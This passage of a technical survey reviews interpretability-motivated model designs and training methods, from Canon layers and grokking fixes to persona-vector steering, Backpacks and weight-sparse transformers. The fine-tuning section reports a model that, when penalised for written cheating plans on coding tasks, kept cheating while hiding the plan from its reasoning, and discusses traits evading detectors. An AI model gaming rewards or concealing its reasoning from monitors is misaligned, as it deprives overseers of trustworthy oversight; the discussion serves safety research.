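Most runs used a single seed and all used private data, but the training loss results are more convincing. At 1.5 billion parameters, shifting gave a lower loss with each of five seeds. At a very high learning rate, all five ordinary models diverged, while all five shifted models trained.

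It is less clear that induction explains the gain. Ablations at 1.5 billion parameters showed that shifting the keys and shifting the values both matter. But in the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model, only 17 of 128 key-value pairs lean towards the arrangement in the example above, which pairs the previous token's key with the current token's value. In 102 pairs, the key and the value lean towards the same token. A model may need only a few induction heads, but the numbers also fit the broader explanation that transformers benefit from any method of mixing neighbouring tokens that takes little compute.

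### Short convolutions in larger models

Allen-Zhu (2025) pursues that broader idea in *Physics of Language Models*, using the same A B ... A example to conclude that attention takes a lot of computation to move information between neighbouring tokens. "Canon layers" move it directly by adding to each token's vector a learned weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. They can go before attention, inside it, before the feed-forward network and inside that network.

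Canon layers had a large effect on synthetic tasks. A one-layer transformer needed 128 numbers per token to copy a 500-token sequence, and adding a Canon layer reduced this to 16. Transformers with Canon layers could also follow chains of links two to four times as long as those without. They improved even when each link spanned 10 to 14 tokens, beyond the layer's four-token window, so the benefit is not limited to recalling single tokens. Canon layers with fixed random weights also helped, which suggests that the layer doesn't need to learn a precise shift.

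In models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of real text, most of the benefit disappeared in the noise between seeds. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports a follow-up with at least ten times as many tokens and better data. These are the results for a Llama-style transformer after a trillion tokens, without and with Canon layers:

| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
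|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how much sooner the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score. Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of the seed, and at every size the worst Canon run beat the best ordinary run on the 13-benchmark average. These results are much stronger evidence of a gain than Xu and colleagues had. In a faster implementation, the Canon layers add only 2% to 3% to the time of a training step.

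The comparison does not isolate the convolutions, though, because the Canon models also apply position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, and every transformer comparison tests the two changes together. Some evidence suggests that the gain involves recall. With 4,000 tokens of unrelated text around five stated birth years, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at retrieving one of them rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. But on a question that required following one link before retrieving a year, nearly all models scored close to chance.

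The same study helps explain the Mamba result. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that corrects its memory before writing to it, beat simpler gated linear attention at every size. With Canon layers added to both, their benchmark averages came within 0.3 points of each other. Mamba2, a successor to Mamba, gained little from them. Allen-Zhu infers that much of the benefit credited to elaborate memory updates comes from mixing nearby tokens. But short convolutions do not replace attention. In the birth-year test with 4,000 tokens of background, the best 8-billion-parameter model without attention scored 50.2%, while the transformer with Canon layers scored 94.6%.

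In 2021, shortly before induction heads were first described, Google researchers used automated search to find Primer, a transformer variant that applies short convolutions to queries, keys and values. The discovery of induction heads gives a reason to add these convolutions and suggests where to put them, but designers could find them without it.

Two open models, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling from Thinking Machines and the 535-billion-parameter Marin, now use short convolutions. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* explains that the convolution handles local context and frees the attention and expert layers for other work. This rationale is closer to Allen-Zhu's than to Xu and colleagues'. Raschka lists convolutions in every block among the details he has seen less often, so they are not yet standard in large transformers.

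### Shortening the delay in grokking

Grokking is a jump in accuracy on unseen examples that comes long after a network has fitted its training examples. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a one-layer transformer learns during the delay. They trained the network on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock, using 30% of all possible pairs.

The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for a handful of whole numbers k. In effect, it places each number on several circles. Attention and the feed-forward network then combine two numbers with the rules of trigonometry, such as:

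cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The score of each possible answer c is a weighted sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)). Every cosine equals one when c is the right answer, so the terms add up, whereas they mostly cancel when c is wrong.

After Nanda and colleagues identified the circuit, they could measure its growth. It formed gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor, so the usual accuracy curve did not show this progress. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped later, as weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

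Grokfast, which Jaerin Lee and colleagues published in 2024, tries to shorten the delay. They treated each parameter's successive gradients, which determine its training updates, as a signal over time. Their hypothesis was that the fast-changing part fits the training examples and the slow-changing part leads to generalisation. Grokfast therefore adds an amplified average of recent gradients to the current one:

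new gradient = g + λ · average(g)

A two-layer transformer with roughly 400,000 parameters, trained on multiplication modulo 97, reached 95% accuracy on unseen examples after 790 steps instead of 39,890, about 50 times sooner. The idea is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' account of a circuit that grows slowly, but it came from studying the delay as a signal and does not use the circuit.

Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2025) asked why networks without weight decay often fail to generalise. A network that already answers every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. Eventually the right answer's term in the softmax becomes so large that rounding erases the others. The loss becomes exactly zero, the gradients vanish, and learning stops. Training at higher numerical precision delayed the stall, which supports this explanation.

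They proposed two fixes. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. The second removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so an update cannot simply scale them up. In small networks on tasks such as addition modulo 113, StableMax let the networks generalise without weight decay, and the second fix removed most of the delay before generalisation. The unmodified networks had stalled, so a speed-up factor for StableMax would mean little.

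Neither paper shows a gain in pretraining a large language model. Such a model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times and never fits it perfectly, so the conditions that cause the delay in these small tasks are mostly absent. Allen-Zhu thinks language models can grok particular reasoning skills, but attributes this to a lack of training examples of intermediate difficulty and recommends better data. Claims of faster training also warrant caution. Allen-Zhu cites a study in which new optimisers with claimed savings of 29% to 50% saved at most 9% against a well-tuned baseline at 1.2 billion parameters.

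### Steering during fine-tuning

A training method can also use a direction in a model that researchers have linked to a behavior. Runjin Chen and colleagues did this in *Persona Vectors* (2025) for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged a trait and under instructions that discouraged it. The difference in average internal activity between the two sets of answers gave a vector for the trait.

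They then fine-tuned two chat models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on data that induced these traits. Some of the data did so unintentionally, for example by containing mistaken answers. The further a model moved along a trait's vector, the more strongly it showed that trait afterwards (correlations of 0.76 to 0.97).

To prevent the change, they added the unwanted vector to the residual stream during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The added vector already supplies what the data would otherwise teach, so the weights need to move less in that direction to fit the data. The method greatly reduced the traits and preserved MMLU scores better than subtracting the vector from a finished model. Steering at one layer was not always enough, and steering at several layers worked better.

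The main objection is that training on internal signals can make them useless for monitoring. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. If training penalises a model whenever a detector finds a bad trait, the model may lose the trait or keep it in a form the detector misses. OpenAI researchers saw a related effect that year when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on coding tasks. After enough training it still cheated, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the plan. Chen and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the vector directly, but this worked less well than steering, possibly because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

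One reply is that steering creates less of this pressure, because the loss does not reward a low reading on the detector and the added vector reduces the need to learn the trait. Another is that developers can keep some detectors out of training and use them only for checking, much as they hold back test data. That protects against a problem specific to one detector, but not against a change that defeats all of them. Chen and colleagues judged the traits from the models' answers as well as from the vectors. A trait that had moved to another direction would probably have shown up in those answers, unless it appeared only in situations that their questions did not cover.

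## Models built to be interpretable: word senses, sparse weights and modules

The main obstacle to building networks that people can understand is superposition, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage it with a new nonlinear function for the feed-forward network, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

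The function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer, so large values suppress small ones. If four neurons have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps about 3.8. If the same signal is spread evenly, so that all four have the value 2, each keeps only 0.5. Training therefore favours giving a feature its own neuron.

Human raters looked at the text that activated each neuron most strongly. They could quickly suggest a single meaning for about 60% of neurons in SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary models. But SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text, so Elhage and colleagues added a normalisation step after it, which restored performance. This step rescales the layer's output and can amplify features that SoLU had shrunk. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that this happens in trained models, and warned that SoLU may make some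 features easier to read by hiding others. Raters who see only a neuron's strongest activations would miss the hidden features.

### Fixed vectors for word senses

In a transformer, a change to one word's vector passes through every later layer, so its effect depends on the context in ways that are hard to predict. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a model without this problem. A Backpack gives every word in its vocabulary several fixed "sense vectors", usually 16, and builds its output from these alone:

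o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

Here C(x_j)_ℓ is sense vector ℓ of the word at position j, and α_ℓij is a non-negative weight that depends on the context. A linear map E turns o_i into a score for each possible next word w, so one sense vector C contributes α(E_w · C) to that word's score. The network that computes α does not take the sense vectors as input, so adding Δ to a sense vector leaves α unchanged and changes the contribution by α(E_w · Δ). The context affects only the size of this change, so an edit that raises a word's score in one sentence cannot lower it in another.

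A Backpack learns its senses without labels, and they are not dictionary meanings. For "science", one vector makes words such as "fiction" and "denial" more likely, and another does the same for "replication" and "citation". Having several senses per word is necessary for good predictions. Mid-sized Backpacks had a perplexity of 38.6 with one sense per word and 26.0 with 16.

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that in the Backpack, sense 10 of many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", predicts a stereotyped pronoun. They measured this bias with prompts such as "My CEO said that", dividing the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Setting sense 10 to zero lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning the reduction for each job lowered it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing the direction between "he" and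 "she" from the job's embedding lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. The Backpack was less biased even before these changes, which they could not explain, and the test covers only one simple kind of sentence.

A Backpack with 170 million parameters had about the same perplexity on web text (20.1) as a transformer with 124 million (20.2), so it needed 37% more parameters to match the transformer. It was better at predicting words that depend on distant context (37.5% against 34.9%) but worse on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues did not train larger Backpacks.

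The guarantee covers how a sense vector affects the scores, but not why the model gives it a high weight in a particular sentence. A 124-million-parameter transformer computes those weights, and it is as hard to interpret as any other transformer. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and think no architecture is. They present sense vectors as a generalisation of word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, so the design draws little on findings about circuits.

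### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to reduce superposition by removing connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many entries.

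To measure the result, they wrote 20 small Python tasks in which a model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task well. The search learns an on-off switch for every neuron and channel, and freezes those it switches off at their average activity. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Freezing everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on that task, while freezing only the circuit severely reduced performance.

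The circuit that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

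A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. Since the average falls as a list gets longer, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. The full model did, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error, making the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets. These successful predictions are better evidence that the circuit is understood than its small size is.

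Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than ordinary ones of the same capability, both to train and to run. Chips multiply full blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed when zeros are scattered among them. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to pretrain a new model a downside that the group accepts because the circuits are so clean.

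Gao and colleagues tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary, dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model that was already trained, with small translators, called "bridges", between the two before every attention and feed-forward block. They trained the sparse model so that the computation could switch from one model to the other partway through and still produce the dense model's predictions. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They describe the results as preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers.

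### Testing the explanations

Pruning can produce a circuit that is small and accurate but does not reflect what the full model does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits on three tasks in English, then pruned for a nonsense task in which the circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

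In another test, the full model had to choose a pronoun for one of two people. It was right on 89% of prompts where the two had different genders and 81% where they had the same gender. Drori pruned the model using only the different-gender prompts. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed on the same-gender prompts, so they must have left out something that the full model uses.

Drori blames the pruning method for these results and does not consider them evidence against sparse training. The experiments also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have produced larger but more faithful circuits.

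In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time, without using tasks or pruning. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is import or from". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little.

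A weight counted as robustly interpretable only if its rule kept working on ten new samples of text. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. This comparison is not quite fair, because the first model was trained on Python and the second on general text. Drori's two models are a better test because they share an architecture and training data, and 9.6% of weights passed in the sparse one, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no explanation of this kind, and the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

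### Experts and routed knowledge

A mixture of experts divides the feed-forward network into parts, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ordinary training does not require an expert to have a clear purpose. In 2025 Xingyi Yang and colleagues designed MoE-X to make the neurons inside the experts easier to interpret. They started from the observation that very wide networks with few active neurons tend to be more interpretable but take a lot of computation to run. A mixture of experts is equivalent to such a network but skips most of the computation.

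MoE-X makes activity within each expert sparse, and its router gives priority to the experts that it estimates will have the fewest active neurons for a token. Yang and colleagues tested it on chess, where they could compare neurons with known facts about the board, and on ordinary text. It had lower perplexity than GPT-2, and its neurons scored better on interpretability than sparse autoencoder features. However, a mixture of experts has more parameters than a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token, so the lower perplexity doesn't show that a model can be made interpretable without hurting its performance.

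Monet, which Jungwoo Park and colleagues published in 2024, has 262,144 experts per layer. To keep the number of parameters manageable, it stores 512 versions of each half of an expert and pairs every first half with every second half. Removing the experts associated with one subject mainly reduced performance on that subject.

Gradient routing lets developers decide in advance where a model stores some kind of knowledge. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Developers label some of the training data, and a mask blocks the updates from that data everywhere except in chosen parts of the network:

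update = mask(data) ⊙ gradient

In one experiment, researchers directed stories about forests and trees to a set of extra neurons, then deleted those neurons after training. The model became much worse at predicting such stories, while its performance on others fell less. The method also worked when they labelled only some of the relevant stories. They explain that once the chosen neurons supply a useful feature, the model also uses it on unlabelled examples, and training on those examples strengthens it there. This puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the feature.

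Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025) used a variant of gradient routing to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did when a standard method had removed the knowledge after training. With gradient routing, developers know which part of a model holds a capability, but the computation inside that part may be as hard to read as before.

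### A layer of concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a much larger interpretable model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, describes a module between the transformer and the output layer. The module rewrites the transformer's final vector as a sum:

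h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 known concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and the model learned a vector for each. It learned the unknown concepts without labels. Because the output layer is linear, every token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual, which is whatever remains. A user can look up which concepts raised a token's score, and strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining.

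The two kinds of concept together account for 87.6% of the contributions to the scores, but that share includes the unknown concepts, which have no human label. The decomposition applies only to the last step, so it doesn't explain how the transformer underneath computed whether a concept was present. Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

The report compares it with six open models on seven benchmarks:

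| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the other models on average and ahead of those with similar compute. But LLaDA, the only other diffusion model in the table, scored 10 points higher with about twice the compute. Some of the deficit comes from a training choice unrelated to concepts. Late in pretraining, Guide Labs masked most of the tokens in each text, which reduced the model's general knowledge. After a short additional run with a more balanced masking schedule, its MMLU score rose from 29.8 to 41.6, while a run that kept the heavy masking ended at 28.0.

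A fairer test of how much the module hurts performance compares otherwise identical models with and without it. Guide Labs trained such pairs over three orders of magnitude of compute, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token models. It reports a small gap in loss that does not grow with scale. The fitted loss curves fall faster with the module, but Guide Labs attributes this to the smallest models, in which the module makes up about 89% of the parameters and holds performance back. At 8 billion parameters, it makes up about 4%.

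The curves predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. An error of that size could hide an increase in loss caused by the module at 8 billion parameters. Training the same model without the module would show whether there is one.

### The price of readability

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can be interpretable without losing any expressive power, contrary to the common view that interpretable models must perform worse. They call a model interpretable if it shares its user's concepts, its output depends only on those concepts, and it combines them in ways the user can follow. They report interpretable language models that perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. Steerling-8B does not meet the second condition, because its unknown concepts and residual can change the output while the known concepts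 stay the same.

The overhead seems to depend mainly on how much of the model people are supposed to be able to read. Backpacks and Steerling-8B make the last step readable with a modest increase in parameters. Weight-sparse transformers try to make every connection readable, which leads to the 100- to 1,000-fold overhead.

Larger sparse models offer a better compromise between performance and interpretability. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its loss fell and its circuits shrank. But they could not keep circuits this readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists that as a challenge. Even if widening continues to help, sparse models would need extra compute.

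Making an ordinary model sparse after training may take less compute than training a sparse model from the start. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small with products of two sparse matrices, then briefly retrained the remaining weights. The converted model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the other model was trained on 2.9 billion. The circuits were comparable on two of four tasks, and the converted model did better on the other two. But both models had about a third as many nonzero weights as GPT-2's original matrices, so the result may not hold at the extreme sparsity that Gao and colleagues used.

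Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than the designers of these architectures assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that ordinary feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. If so, researchers can trace some circuits without changing the architecture.

Gao and colleagues propose training sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that the same circuit patterns appear in larger, ordinary models. They do not expect to build a frontier model with sparse weights, but they suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, where even a partial explanation might be worth the effort.
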